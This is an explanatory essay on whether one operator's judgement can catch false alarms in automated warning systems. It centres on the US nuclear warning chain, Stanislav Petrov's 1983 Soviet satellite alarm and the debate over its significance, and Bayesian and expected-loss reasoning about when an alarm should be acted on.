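# Relying on one person's judgement to catch false alarms in automated warning systems

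## What an automated warning system does and what overriding it means

An automated warning system uses sensors and computers to monitor conditions and raise an alarm when the readings match a dangerous event. Hospitals use such systems to detect a failing heart, airliners carry them to detect high ground ahead, and the United States and Russia use them to detect missiles. The alarm usually goes to an operator, the person on duty who must report it, act on it or dismiss it. A false alarm is a warning of an event that is not happening. A miss is the opposite error, in which the system, or the person who dismisses its warning, fails to recognise a real event. An operator who suspects a false alarm may have only minutes to decide, and where the danger is a nuclear attack, either acting on a false alarm or dismissing a real one could be catastrophic. In the best-known case, in September 1983,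 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a satellite warning of American missiles to be false. The effect of such a judgement depends on where the operator stands in the chain between sensor and response.

### From sensor to response

After two false alerts in June 1980, the US Senate's Armed Services Committee asked two of its members, Hart and Goldwater, to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), describes the whole American warning chain, which starts with satellites that detect the infrared glow of a burning rocket motor. Computers classify the glow by comparing it with the recorded signatures of Soviet missiles. Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground glow in similar ways, so the comparison yields a degree of resemblance, and somebody has to set the threshold, the degree at which the system raises an alarm.

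Some minutes later, ground radars provide a second kind of evidence by tracking the missile itself rather than its heat. Americans call this cross-check "dual phenomenology", which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains as the use of "two independent information sources using different physical principles". In 1980 the results appeared on displays at four command posts, including the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which assessed warnings, and Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles.

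From there, people assessed the warning in up to three levels of conference. Duty officers at the command posts first held a "missile display conference" to decide what the data meant. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a "threat assessment conference" brought in senior officers and could order protective steps. A "missile attack conference" would have added the president. By Hart and Goldwater's figures, in 1979 and the first half of 1980 officers held 147 display conferences on detections that might have threatened North America, in addition to 3,703 routine ones. They record four threat assessment conferences, caused by a decaying rocket body in low orbit, exercise data that someone had fed into the live computer, a real Soviet training launch, and a faulty chip. Nobody had ever called a missile attack conference.

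The faulty chip shows that an error can enter at any stage of a warning system. It was in the communications equipment, after the computers that analysed the sensor data, and it replaced some zeros in a routine test message with 2s. Strategic Air Command's screens then showed missiles on the way, and its duty controller sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines. Within minutes the command posts concluded that the data were wrong, because the sensors showed no launch, the numbers followed no pattern that an attack would produce, and different posts had different attacks on their screens.

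A year later, the Office of Technology Assessment's *MX Missile Basing*, a study for Congress, distinguished electronic failures from human errors in a way that fits this episode. Electronics tend to fail at random, and random garbage seldom resembles a plausible attack. People are good at correcting errors, but they also make highly structured ones, such as loading an exercise tape into a live computer, which a machine has little ability to correct. According to the study, the risk is highest where the two weaknesses combine. That is a reason to have a person check the machine, but it also suggests that the convincing false alarms will come from human mistakes.

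### False alarms, misses and the threshold

The system had to be sensitive enough to miss no launch without overwhelming its staff with irrelevant detections, and Hart and Goldwater called this balance "a continuing problem". To see why this problem persists, suppose a computer scores every hot spot from 0 to 100 for its resemblance to a rocket plume. It scores ten real launches and a thousand harmless sources, such as forest fires and sunlight on high cloud. Most launches score high and most harmless sources score low, but some dim launches score below some bright fires.

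| Alarm threshold | Launches detected | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| 60 | 9 | 1 | 15 |
| 40 | 10 | 0 | 90 |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 40 lets in the three dim launches, and with them 88 more fires and clouds. As long as the two groups overlap, no setting removes both errors. Better evidence can, because a sharper sensor, or a second sensor of a different kind, pulls the groups apart. (How far to believe any single alarm is a further calculation, which depends on how rare real launches are.)

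Designers who most fear missing a real threat will set the threshold low and leave people to sort the real alarms from the false ones. The 147 conferences were the ordinary result of that choice. Officers at NORAD dismissed alarms as part of their daily work and were not defying the system when they did.

The person deciding how to respond can make the same two errors. Carnegie Endowment (2019) sorts a president's possible outcomes by whether the attack is real and whether he orders an immediate response. A false alarm that leads to no launch is only a close call. The alarm and the decision therefore need separate scores, because a person can correctly override a false alarm or wrongly dismiss a real one.

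### Who acts, and what silence does

Systems differ in what happens if the operator does nothing, and there are three basic arrangements.

In the simplest arrangement, the system alerts a person, who then acts, as with a household smoke alarm. If that person stays silent, nobody responds, which is harmless when the alarm is false but amounts to a miss when the fire is real. Delay has the same effect to a lesser degree. One person's silence doesn't have this effect when the alarm reaches several people at once. The American satellites sent data directly to all four command posts, so no single duty officer could suppress a satellite warning by not reporting it.

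Other systems prepare an action but take it only if a person approves, an arrangement known as having a human in the loop. No response has the same effect as a refusal. The drawback is that the system can't act if the person is unreachable or dead. The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) promises a human in the loop for every action critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

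A system can also act unless a person stops it. Some hotel fire panels give the night porter a few minutes to cancel before they sound the alarm through the building. An operator who is too slow to respond then has the same effect as one who agrees with the alarm. The Office of Technology Assessment described a nuclear version among the options for a future missile force, without recommending it. The president would choose responses in advance, and the crews of airborne command posts would carry them out unless he intervened, even if he was dead. Another option was to accept that no prompt launch would take place if an attack killed the leadership first.

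A warning system can also appear to have a human check when the person in it has nothing to decide. Until June 1980, Strategic Air Command instructed its duty officer to alert the bomber and tanker force on any indication of attack, so he only relayed the warning. After the false alerts, the instruction changed to require him, under most conditions, to first compare data received directly from the sensors with data from NORAD.

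### What counts as an override

A person overrides a warning when they use their own judgement to treat it as wrong or to stop the response it calls for. Several other acts look similar.

The new instruction at Strategic Air Command required checking. An officer who compares two data streams has not yet rejected a warning, and the comparison may show whether it is real. The more the comparison settles, the less depends on his own judgement. He overrides the system in the full sense only when he rejects a warning with no checks left or no time to make them.

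An operator can also pass a warning on while expressing doubt about it. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, Blair (2019), a former missile launch officer, reconstructs the American procedure minute by minute. In his account, early-warning teams must report "no", "medium" or "high" confidence that a missile threat exists. If a team reports "medium", it records its doubt but the warning still goes to the president. The team overrides the warning only if it reports "no", which stops the warning from going further.

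Withholding a warning goes further than reporting it as false, because an officer's superiors can't question his judgement if he never tells them the alarm sounded. Not all withholding is override, since a person may keep quiet out of panic or in the hope that the screen will clear.

Refusing an order to launch is different from overriding a warning, because someone with authority has already decided and the issue is obedience more than whether the sensors were right. American service members must carry out all legal orders to launch, as the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, points out, but a warning does not oblige the president to launch. A president who believes the warning but chooses to wait has not overridden it either.

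In *Too Close for Comfort*, Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014) list thirteen incidents and argue that individual decisions, "often in disobedience of protocol", have several times prevented nuclear use. Only four of the thirteen began with a report from a sensor or warning computer: the 1979 exercise tape, the 1980 chip failure, the 1983 Soviet alarm and a Norwegian research rocket that Russian radar operators took for a possible missile in 1995. The rest grew out of escalating crises, misread exercises, espionage and a coup. They may well show the value of prudence, but they are poor evidence about whether operators can spot a false alarm.

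An operator with the authority to override an alarm also needs time, information that the alarm itself does not supply, and a means of stopping the response. In June 1980 NORAD had no display of what its own equipment was sending to the other command posts. Its officers could truthfully report that they had no sign of a launch, but they could not see the false message that they needed to explain. A missile response can be stopped only before launch. Planners in the Eisenhower administration already recognised that a commander could recall bombers but not ballistic missiles, according to documents published by the National Security Archive (2019), a non-governmental research group.

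### Nuclear postures and the time they allow

How much a warning matters depends on when a state plans to fire. Under launch on warning, the state fires its missiles after sensors report an attack but before any warhead lands, so the decision depends entirely on the sensors and the people who read them. Under launch under attack, as *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) uses the term, the state waits for the first nuclear detonations, which a satellite fault cannot produce. A state that plans to "ride out" the attack and retaliate afterward waits even longer, and uses the warning mainly to move leaders and aircraft out of danger.

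The terms "launch on warning" and "launch under attack" are not used consistently. The National Security Archive notes that during the Cold War the US Joint Chiefs of Staff defined both as a launch between detection and the first impact, while Strategic Air Command used "launch under attack" only for a launch that waited for confirmation. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress required, uses "employ before destruction" instead of either term. A statement that a country "has launch under attack" may therefore refer to a launch before or after the first explosion, and readers need to check which the writer means.

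The United States keeps the option of launching under attack, but the Department of Defense states that the country does not depend on it for a credible response and that planners must keep reducing any pressure to use it. Hays describes the remaining vagueness as deliberate. Chambers and colleagues defend the option because an attacker who cannot be sure of destroying the missiles in their silos has less reason to try. *Launch Under Attack*, in War on the Rocks, replies that the United States would retaliate against a genuine attack anyway, so the option makes a launch more likely only when the alarm is false. That argument is strong if enough submarines, communications and leaders would survive to retaliate, and if the attacker knows it. Chambers and colleagues themselves call submarines on patrol highly survivable, and the remaining dispute is mostly over whether the chain of command would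 survive as well.

A missile fired from a silo in Russia takes about half an hour to reach the United States. Blair divides that half hour as follows.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the rocket plumes |
| 4 | Warning teams must report their confidence |
| 4–9 | If it is medium or high, staff notify the president and call advisers |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president |
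| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates and decides |
| 18–22 | The order goes out and crews authenticate it |
| 22–27 | American missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to land |

The operators at the start of the warning chain have about three minutes, and they must report before any ground radar can confirm or contradict the satellites. The president has perhaps seven minutes. An attack from submarines close to the coast could shorten these times. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that submarine missiles could hit Washington within 5 to 10 minutes of launch and the central United States within 8 to 15, and that the time left for a decision could range from 20 minutes to none.

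A state prepared to ride out the attack can wait the whole half hour, but one that plans to launch before the missiles land needs someone to catch a false alarm within that time. According to Chambers and colleagues, American staff correctly identified every past false missile warning before it came to a presidential decision.

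## Stanislav Petrov and the Soviet false alarm of 1983

American officers could catch a false alarm by comparing one kind of sensor with another. By September 1983 the Soviet Union could compare satellite data with radar data, but its satellites had been in full service for less than a year and often broke down. Stanislav Petrov, a 44-year-old lieutenant colonel, was in charge of the satellites' command centre on the night they signalled an American attack.

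Most of the evidence about that night comes from Petrov's own interviews. Pavel Podvig (2025) points out in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that written records of Soviet nuclear accidents hardly exist, so historians depend on memoirs and on what participants later told journalists. The fullest reconstruction, David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand* (2009), draws on interviews with Petrov. Several popular accounts retell Hoffman, so where they agree, they are often all relying on Petrov's memory.

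### The new satellites

Soviet engineers began work on the satellite system, Oko (an old Russian word for "eye"), in the early 1970s. It started limited operations in 1978 and went on combat duty in 1982. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, reports that only seven of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, worked for more than 100 days. Podvig also reports that the satellites carried explosive charges that went off if a satellite lost contact with the ground, and that 11 out of 31 satellites had destroyed themselves this way before engineers removed the charges in 1983.

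Oko's sensors could detect a burning rocket motor against black space but not against the Earth's surface. The satellites therefore viewed the American missile fields at a shallow angle, past the planet's edge, so that a rising missile would appear against space. They covered the fields in turn from long elliptical orbits. Podvig counts seven satellites in operation in September 1983, while *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) gives nine. The satellites were meant to give earlier warning than Soviet radars, which could detect warheads only as they came over the horizon, at most about 15 minutes before impact. Forden and colleagues put the warning from satellites at perhaps 30 minutes.

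Computers classified what the satellites detected and raised the alarm automatically. Operators also had a live picture from the satellites' smaller telescopes as an auxiliary check. Petrov knew the computers unusually well. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2019), he was deputy head of the department of combat algorithms and spent most of his time fine-tuning the warning software. He also worked regular 12-hour shifts at the command centre, a secret site called Serpukhov-15, southwest of Moscow.

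### The night of 26 September

The alarm came shortly after midnight. Most accounts date it to 26 September, but Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, says Petrov started his shift on the evening of the 26th, which would move the alarm to the 27th. Podvig notes on the website of his Russian Nuclear Forces Project that a semi-official Russian history places the episode in July, perhaps by mistake.

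Petrov described the first minutes in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, published for the thirtieth anniversary. A siren howled and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". The computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". He sat and stared at the screen for a few seconds. About a minute later the siren sounded again for a second missile, then for a third, fourth and fifth, and the display changed from "launch" to "missile strike". Podvig's account has a longer gap of a few minutes between the first report and the others.

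The crew checked the equipment and the software and found no fault. The operators watching the satellite picture, however, saw no missile. (The BBC calls these colleagues "satellite radar operators", but Podvig's description of a visual channel fits the satellites' equipment better.)

Petrov then telephoned the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. Accounts conflict most over this call. The BBC's article first states that he decided not to report the launches to his superiors, then describes him making the call. Forden and colleagues write that he "took no action", and they think that the General Staff was calling him. But Petrov also said that he reported the alarm as false in an Associated Press interview published by the Los Angeles Times, *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50*, and Podvig accepts that he did so. The timing is less certain.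 Petrov told the Russian news agency TASS that he had called after two minutes, according to *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), an article from the PIR Center, a Russian think tank. According to Russia Matters, he had ten minutes to decide.

Podvig concludes that the computers had probably sent the first alarm up the whole chain of command to the General Staff before Petrov gave his assessment. According to *Soviet / Russian False Alarms*, an undated list published by GlobalSecurity, the false data stopped at the early-warning command post. The list gives no source for this, whereas Podvig draws on Russian histories of the warning forces, in which alarms reached the General Staff fairly often.

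After he made the call, Petrov could only wait. If he was wrong, the first warheads would land within half an hour. He later told the BBC that after 23 minutes he realised nothing had happened.

A high-level commission investigated and reportedly found that the software had mishandled the satellite's signal in difficult lighting. Forden and colleagues later proposed a cause for that lighting. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the highest point of its orbit, and a line from it through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have pointed at the sun. High clouds over the base could then have reflected sunlight into the infrared sensors. The shallow viewing angle, which normally kept out stray sunlight, would have made the reflection stronger. As one cloud after another reflected sunlight, the computer would have counted each as a launch. If so, all five reports had a single cause,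 and the last four added no evidence to the first. Forden and colleagues call this explanation a guess, although many later accounts state it as fact.

### Petrov's reasons for disbelief

Petrov explained his decision many times, and some of his reasons are stronger than others. The best known is that five missiles were too few. His training had taught him to expect hundreds, because an attacker would want to destroy the Soviet missiles before anyone could fire them. This is a strong reason, since a faulty sensor can easily report five launches and an American war plan almost certainly would not call for so few. But it depends on a guess about the enemy's intentions. A few warheads might have been aimed at the Soviet leadership, and Soviet planners worried enough about this to build backup ways of ordering retaliation. Missiles from Montana would have been a poor choice for such a strike,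 though, because they would have taken half an hour to arrive. A more practical problem is that the number was still rising while Petrov was deciding. If he really called after two minutes, he could hardly have been sure that it would stop at five.

He also thought a surprise attack was unlikely, even in a tense year. But Soviet documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) indicate that senior figures in the intelligence services, the military and the Politburo feared, to varying degrees, a Western first strike under cover of NATO's autumn exercises. An officer who shared those fears could have found the same report of five launches easier to believe.

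Petrov also doubted the alert because it seemed too good. He told the BBC that a target had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checks, and he doubted that this was possible in the circumstances. Most people would have taken the result as evidence of a real launch, which should also pass the checks. It suggests a false alarm only if real launches usually do less well on them. Petrov was better placed than most to judge that, because he spent his working days adjusting the software. The sunlight theory also fits his suspicion, since a mirror-like reflection would have sent the sensors an unusually strong signal.

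Petrov distrusted the system because it was new, and the satellites' record supported his distrust. Podvig writes that operators in general thought the Soviet warning systems unreliable and interpreted ambiguous signals with that in mind. But a system's poor reputation is a reason to doubt all its alarms equally, including a true one. Petrov could take it as a reason to look for other evidence, but he couldn't use it to predict what that evidence would show.

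The other evidence was that neither the satellite picture nor radar confirmed the alarm. The picture was useful, although it came from the same satellites that had raised the alarm. Petrov's accounts of how he used it vary, as the PIR Center article points out. In some interviews he said he was forbidden to use what the operators told him, and in others he said it helped him decide. Both could be true if he took notice of something he had been instructed to ignore.

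Radar is the weakest part of Petrov's explanation. He told the Associated Press that ground radar could not confirm a launch, and that he trusted it more than the satellites. But the radars gave at most 15 minutes' warning, so they could not detect a missile from Montana for roughly the first 15 minutes of its flight. They would have shown nothing when he called, whether or not the attack was real. The lack of a radar detection became evidence of a false alarm only during the wait that followed. The Soviet Union had also built over-the-horizon radars, which bounced signals off the upper atmosphere to detect launches almost immediately, but Podvig found that they never played a significant part in early warning.

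All this left Petrov unsure. He told both the BBC and the Associated Press that he had put the odds of a real attack at 50-50. An American warning team with that much doubt would presumably have reported "medium" confidence, yet Petrov told headquarters that the alarm was false. Perhaps his procedure gave him no way to report doubt, or perhaps he felt surer in 1983 than he remembered thirty years later. He may also have deliberately expressed more confidence than he had. A film about him has him say he did not want to be responsible for a nuclear war, but he told the Associated Press that he had had no time for such thoughts. He was trying to decide how reliable the computer's information was.

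### Whether he overrode the system or disobeyed orders

Petrov overrode the warning at least in the sense that he treated it as false, even though the computer had given it the highest rating and the crew had found no fault. He did so before radar could confirm or rule out an attack. It is doubtful that he stopped anything. If the alarm had already gone up the chain of command automatically, his superiors had to choose between the computer's warning and his opinion that it was false.

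People who call his decision disobedience mean different things by it. According to the Arms Control Association, Petrov later reported that he had defied military protocol and refused to pass the alert to Moscow. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Stanislav Petrov And The Day the World Almost Ended (Really)* says he broke the rules by telling his superiors that the alarm was false before he knew that it was. A refusal to report is hard to reconcile with his telephone call, and the computers had already sent the alarm, so he could not have withheld it.

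The charge that he reported more than he knew is more plausible. The BBC reported that the decision was the duty officer's, but that protocol required him to base it on the computer readouts. If so, Petrov had the authority to decide, but not on the grounds he used. Even so, he recalled no rule about how long he could think before reporting, and his superiors later reprimanded him for mistakes in the logbook. Without the text of his instructions, the evidence shows at most that he departed from a procedure, and Petrov himself is the main source for that.

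The PIR Center article goes further and denies that Petrov had any decision to make. It argues that the duty officer's job was to report the alarm to the main warning centre, which would compare it with data from other sensors before telling anyone who could order retaliation. Forden and colleagues instead describe Petrov's centre as responsible for validating the satellites' warnings before forwarding them. In Podvig's account, which falls between these two, the centre passed its information to the early-warning army, which added its own assessment. Podvig also writes that the system's designers were proud that computers rather than people judged the signals.

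The article also relies on Vasily Lata, a retired lieutenant general, who wrote that Oko was still in trial operation and outside the "control loop", and that the officers on duty had no experience with it. If he is right about the control loop, the alarm could not have led to a launch. Podvig contradicts him, writing in his histories that Oko was on combat duty from 1982 and that its alarm probably reached the General Staff. The Soviet military had accepted the system for service while it was still full of faults, and Lata may be overstating this.

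Lata's rank and background make his account worth hearing, but the article that reports it is a weak source. Its author, a graduate of the think tank's internship programme, relies largely on one exchange of letters with him in 2020 and dismisses Western interest in Petrov as propaganda. The other sensors it refers to for checking the alarm are the over-the-horizon radars, which Podvig regards as a failure. The article is more useful for its list of Petrov's inconsistencies. For instance, Petrov once described a red button at the command post, under a sealed cap and connected to nothing, but Lata says no such button existed. Such inconsistencies are a reason to treat the details with caution, but they do little to undermine the main events, which do not depend on Petrov's word alone. His former commander, Yuri Votintsev, made the incident public in the 1990s.

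### Whether he prevented a war

The standard account, as in the National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov*, credits his decision with preventing a mistaken nuclear attack on the United States and its allies. That is true only if a different report from Petrov would have convinced the command centres above him and then led Soviet leaders to launch.

Bruce Blair, the former missile launch officer, thought the danger was real. He believed that the whole Soviet system, not just its leader Yuri Andropov or the KGB, expected an attack in 1983 and was ready to retaliate very quickly. He called the system nervous and prone to mistakes, and in 2000 he told American television that the United States had never come closer to accidental nuclear war. Events at the time support his view. On 1 September Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. NATO was preparing a nuclear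 weapons exercise, Able Archer 83, and the United States was about to deploy missiles in West Germany that could reach the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes. Petrov told the BBC that nobody would have questioned a report confirming the attack. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB chief of foreign counter-intelligence, worried less about retaliation than about a pre-emptive strike, which a confirmed warning might have persuaded Soviet leaders to launch.

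Podvig replies that Petrov was too far from the decision, and that the Soviet Union did not intend to launch on warning. At least three command centres stood above him, those of the early-warning army, the Air Defence Forces and the General Staff. Since the late 1960s the country had planned to ride out an attack, and in the early 1980s it began moving towards launch under attack, which here meant firing only after the first detonations. One reason for waiting was that the Soviet Union had no radars close to the United States, so its leaders would have had very little time to launch between radar confirmation and the first explosions. They were also confident that enough missiles would survive.

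| Stage | Who acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Warning computers | Classify the threat as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch |
| Assessment | The command centres above the satellite unit | Judge whether the alarm is real |
| Conference | Political and military leaders, on a secure network | Agree on a response |
| Preliminary command | The same leaders | Makes it physically possible to transmit a launch order, but fires nothing |
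| Confirmation | General Staff | Waits for nuclear detonations on Soviet territory |
| Launch order | The leaders, or a reserve command post if it has lost contact with them | Fires the surviving missiles |

Under this procedure, a false satellite alarm that fooled everyone could have led to a preliminary command but not a launch, because sunlight on clouds would not have caused the explosions required for one. Retaliation was not automatic even after a real detonation, and the leaders might have treated a single one as an accident. "Nobody would've pressed the button," Podvig told Korducki. He also cites an incident in January 1978, when a commander at a radar site ran training data on a live computer and the General Staff received a false report of a Chinese attack. Officers cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact, and nobody had activated the retaliation procedure.

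Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian major general, also played down Petrov's decision. He told the Associated Press that Soviet leaders would have waited for radar to confirm the attack. That is a lower standard than waiting for explosions, but radar would still have exposed this error. Podvig (1994) had noted that the Soviet Union never completed its radar network and so could not strictly follow the rule requiring two kinds of sensor, which made the satellites more important. The gaps probably did not matter in this case, because the country's first two warning radars, in service since 1970, faced the path that missiles from the United States would take.

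Podvig makes a stronger case than Blair because he follows the alarm through each stage that could have led to a launch, whereas Blair writes mainly about the state of mind of the people involved. But Podvig's conclusion is less secure than his remark about the button suggests. He takes much of the procedure from books and interviews by former insiders, and he accepts that the Soviet system was technically able to launch on warning. In 2000 he and his co-authors called the incident "all but disastrous" and wrote that the arrangements for authorising a launch at that time were unclear.

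The three layers of assessment would not have been fully independent either. Until radar could contribute, all three would have relied on data from the same satellites, and if Petrov had confirmed the alarm, those assessing it after him would have known that an expert on the software believed it. It is also hard to know whether frightened leaders would have followed a procedure that required them to wait for the first explosion.

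Podvig also answers Kalugin's fear of pre-emption, arguing that the Soviet Union had neither a plan nor the capability for a first strike against American strategic forces. Neither side of the dispute can rule out a smaller danger. If Soviet leaders had issued a preliminary command and raised the readiness of their forces, the United States might have noticed and responded in kind, which would have been dangerous in the autumn of 1983. Petrov's report made this less likely by helping his superiors reach the right assessment. It probably did not prevent a nuclear launch, because someone above him would probably have recognised the alarm as false, and even if nobody had, the missiles would probably have stayed in their silos. Chatham House, the British think tank, discusses the incident as a case of relying on people as gatekeepers against catastrophe. On Podvig's account, Petrov was one of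 several gatekeepers, and others after him could still have stopped a launch.

Even if Podvig is right, Petrov made a sound call. An attack by five missiles made little sense, the satellite picture showed no launch, and the system had a record of faults. Podvig praises the decision and thinks it took courage to contradict the computers. The procedure that made a false confirmation less dangerous would also have limited the damage if Petrov had dismissed a real attack. His mistake might have delayed the preliminary command, but the radars would have raised a second alarm about 15 minutes later, and retaliation would have had to wait for the explosions in any case. Petrov could not count on any of this from his post at Serpukhov-15. He told the BBC that he had known "perfectly well that nobody would be able to correct my mistake".

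## When an alarm should be disbelieved

Petrov put the odds of a real attack at 50-50 and reported a false alarm. Whether that made sense depends on how likely an attack was once the alarm had sounded, and how likely it had to be to justify the risks of a given response. Probability theory gives a method for calculating both, but the figures used in the calculation must come from elsewhere.

### How an alarm changes the probability of attack

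An alarm from an accurate system can be far more likely to be false than real, even though people naturally assume the opposite. A detection rate of 95% means that an attack has a 95% chance of triggering an alarm, but the operator needs to know how likely an attack is once the alarm has sounded. This posterior probability also depends on the base rate, which is how often attacks happen overall.

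Bayes' rule connects the two. Let *p* be the probability of an attack on a given day, *d* the probability that the system detects an attack, and *f* the probability of a false alarm on a day without one. An alarm can come from a detected attack, with probability *dp*, or from a false alarm, with probability *f*(1 − *p*). The posterior probability is the share of alarms that come from attacks:

P(attack, given an alarm) = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

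In an invented example, the probability of an attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000 (about one attack every 270 years), and the warning system detects 95% of attacks and gives one false alarm per 1,000 days. Over ten million days, the system would detect 95 of 100 attacks and give about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 0.9% of its alarms would be real. An alarm would raise the estimated probability of an attack almost a thousandfold, but it would still almost certainly be false.

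The same arithmetic applies to devices that warn drivers of an impending crash. In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) concluded that even a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate would mostly sound when no collision was coming, because collisions are so rare. Suppose a device detects 99% of impending collisions and sounds in only 0.5% of harmless situations. If one situation in 1,000 is dangerous, about one alarm in six is true. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, about one alarm in 50 from the same device is true.

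A crisis changes the result for the opposite reason, since the system stays the same but an attack becomes more likely. If the daily probability of attack rises to 1 in 1,000, the risk over a two-week crisis is about 1.4%. Ten million such days would bring 9,500 detected attacks and still about 10,000 false alarms. An alarm would then be real about 49% of the time, which happens to be close to the odds Petrov remembered.

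The operator can then take into account what the alarm looks like. Suppose that 5% of real attacks but 80% of false alarms appear as a small salvo, a launch of only a few missiles. A false alarm is then 16 times as likely as an attack to look like a small salvo. The easiest way to use this figure, called a likelihood ratio, is to convert the probability of attack to odds and divide by 16. In the crisis the odds of attack are about 0.95 to 1, so a small salvo lowers them to about 0.06 to 1, a probability of about 6%.

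| Evidence (invented numbers) | Probability of attack, calm | Probability of attack, crisis |
|---|---|---|
| No alarm considered yet | 0.001% | 0.1% |
| Alarm | 0.9% | 49% |
| Alarm showing a few missiles | 0.06% | 6% |
| Alarm showing many missiles | 4% | 82% |

Even in the bottom row, the calm-day alarm is probably false. That row's figures also depend on how often false alarms look large. An exercise tape written to resemble a full attack would easily pass the size test, so a service that often ran exercises on live computers would have to lower the 82% figure.

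Further evidence updates the probability in the same way. *Bayesian Analysis of Target Detection with Enhanced Receiver Operating Characteristic* (2019) explains, for radar, that the posterior probability after one measurement becomes the starting point for the next. But each new piece of evidence must be weighed given everything already counted. For example, the radars had detected nothing when Petrov telephoned, which called for no adjustment because it was too early for them to detect anything.

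Repeated alarms from a common cause call for the same care. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which a disease affects one patient in 1,000, and a doctor and a computer each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy. One flag means a 6.5% chance of disease. Two flags mean an 83.1% chance if the doctor and the computer make their errors independently. But if both relied on the same misleading X-rays, the doctor might also wrongly flag half of the healthy patients whom the computer flags. Two flags would then mean only about a 9% chance, if nothing else changed. Someone who didn't notice the overlap would still believe the chance was 83%, an error that Amin and colleagues call correlation neglect. An operator could make the same error with five launch reports all caused by sunlight on a row of clouds.

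### How probable an attack must be before anyone acts

A 6% chance of nuclear attack is an enormous danger, even though the probability is low. Whether the operator should "believe" the alarm at 6% depends on the proposed response.

Let *L_F* be the loss from acting on a false alarm, compared with correctly doing nothing, and *L_M* the loss from ignoring a real one, compared with acting in time. If the probability of attack is *P*, acting has an expected loss of (1 − *P*) × *L_F*, and ignoring the alarm has an expected loss of *P* × *L_M*. Acting is better when the expected loss from ignoring the alarm is the larger of the two, which rearranges to:

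Act if *P* > *L_F* / (*L_F* + *L_M*)

The threshold is 50% if both mistakes are equally bad, and 1% if a miss is 99 times as bad as a needless response. The table applies the formula to three responses. The losses are again invented, and one unit is the disruption caused by one needless alert conference.

| Response | Loss if the alarm is false | Loss from not responding if it is real | Act above |
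|---|---|---|---|
| Report a possible attack to superiors | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Evacuate people to shelters | 100 | 5,000 | 2% |
| Launch missiles before the attack lands | 100,000 | 10,000 | 91% |

The crisis alarm with a small salvo has a 6% chance of being true, which justifies a report and an evacuation but is far too low to justify a launch. An alarm of unspecified size on a calm day has a 0.9% chance, which justifies only the report. An operator who asks only whether the alarm is true will miss this difference, and so will anyone who judges the operator by that question alone.

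In the launch row, the loss from failing to launch is only the further harm that a prompt launch would have prevented, chiefly the destruction of missiles in their silos and of the means to order their use. It excludes the millions of deaths a real nuclear attack would cause, because launching doesn't stop the incoming warheads. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, describe a "use-it-or-lose-it point" after which an attack could prevent a coordinated response. The more forces a country has that would survive a first strike, and the surer its leaders are of reaching them, the less it loses by waiting and the closer to certainty it should be before it launches. A leader who thought waiting would be as disastrous as starting a war by mistake would use a threshold of 50%, and would launch at the 82% in the bottom row of the earlier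 table.

The threshold for reporting an alarm to superiors is low only if they treat the report as information. Suppose they treat it as confirmation instead, and one in a hundred false alarms confirmed this way leads to a mistaken launch. With the losses in the table, that adds 1,000 units to the loss from a false report and raises the threshold from 0.1% to about 50%. An operator in such a system has good reason to suppress an alarm that an operator elsewhere should report. This problem is less severe if the operator can report a probability, because superiors who are told "6%" are less likely to act as if the alarm had been confirmed.

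The formula leaves out the option of waiting. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2018) models an intelligence analyst who must repeatedly decide whether to alert a superior or keep watching. A warning that arrives too late for the planned response counts as a miss. The analyst should wait only while the expected value of the next signals is greater than the risk of running out of time. For a duty officer who expects radar data in ten minutes, this favours delaying a launch but hardly delaying a report. However, the method requires many judgements, and an officer with three minutes can make only one or two rough comparisons. In the paper's worked example of Pearl Harbor, the part of the model representing Japanese intentions alone took 103 probability assessments, more than half of them repetitions, and Blum and Paté-Cornell expect real users to need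 software.

Assigning the losses is no easier. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* applies a likelihood-ratio test to attack warnings. It rejects the power law as a description of how severe wars are because the power law's average is infinite. A planner who used the power law would have no finite expected loss to put into the formula.

### What a person can add to the machine

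If the operator knows only that the alarm has sounded, every alarm is equally likely to be real as far as he can tell, so he should respond to every one in the same way. A fixed setting in the computer could always comply or always refuse just as well as he could. He improves on the machine only if he has information it did not use, or background knowledge that lets him draw more from the information it did use.

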